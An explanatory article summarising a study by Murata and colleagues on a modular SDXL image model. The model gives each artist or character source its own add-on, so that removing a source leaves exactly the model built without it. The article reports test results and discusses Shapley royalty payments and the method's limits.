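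The values w₁, w₂ and so on determine how strongly each source affects the picture. The method splits the prompt into parts, such as single words and pairs of words, and gives each source a relevance score r_g for each part. For a given part, the source's share is

r_g / ( w₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … )

where w₀ is a constant that reserves some of the total for the base model. Each source then receives its largest share from any part of the prompt.

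Suppose w₀ = 1 and two artists have relevance scores of 6 and 3 for the same part. Their shares are 60% and 30%. If the first artist withdraws, the second artist's share rises to 3/4, or 75%, the same as if the first had never taken part.

Removing a source therefore gives exactly the model the company would have built without it. This works because each add-on depends only on its own source, and a fixed rule calculates the shares from the remaining sources alone. A network trained on all the sources to choose between them would break the guarantee, because it would retain information about the removed source. Murata and colleagues checked 72 removals for each of seven versions of the method, and every result was identical to the last bit.

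The test used four artificial artists and five invented characters, with SDXL as the base model. Each prompt named a character and described a scene that suited particular artists. The first two columns of figures are for these prompts, and the last is for ordinary captions that none of the sources fitted:

| Method | Right character and style | Match to the prompt (CLIPScore) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
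| SDXL alone | 0% | 29.9 | 24.7 |
| Separate add-ons, equal weights | 0% | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| One add-on trained on everything | 21% | 25.2 | 34.7 |
| Best version by Murata and colleagues | 64% | 23.9 | 25.6 |

In this test, keeping the sources separate did not reduce quality overall. The best version did much better than ordinary joint training at combining the right character and style, and it barely affected pictures that needed none of the sources. Its CLIPScore was slightly lower, so its pictures matched the rest of the prompt a little less well. When the nine add-ons were weighted equally, each had a ninth of its full strength, which was too weak to draw the character.

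The method still failed to combine the right character and style in 36% of the pictures. In a second test, it filled in missing parts of cabinet pictures. When it had to combine two sources, it succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 79% when the researchers chose the right sources by hand. Much of the remaining quality loss therefore seems to come from choosing the wrong sources, which better selection rules might fix.

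A company could use such a model to calculate exact Shapley payments, because it can assemble the model for any group of sources without retraining. But the payments would depend on how the company sets the weights. Murata and colleagues varied a setting that divides the weight between two artists who both suit a prompt. At one extreme, the artists received equal credit on average. Raising the setting gave more of the credit to the artist whose work fitted the prompt better, although neither artist's works nor add-on had changed. Dividing the weight equally also weakened the artists' style in the pictures. Contracts with artists would therefore have to specify how the weights are set as well as the royalty rate.

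The guarantee doesn't cover the base model, which may already have learned from the same artists. A company could avoid this by combining the method with a base model like the one in *Opt-In Art*, which was trained almost entirely on photographs and still learned a painter's style from a few works. Each consenting artist would then have a separate add-on, which the company could delete if the artist withdrew. Murata and colleagues tested at most 19 sources, so it is unclear how well their method would choose among thousands of artists, many with similar styles.
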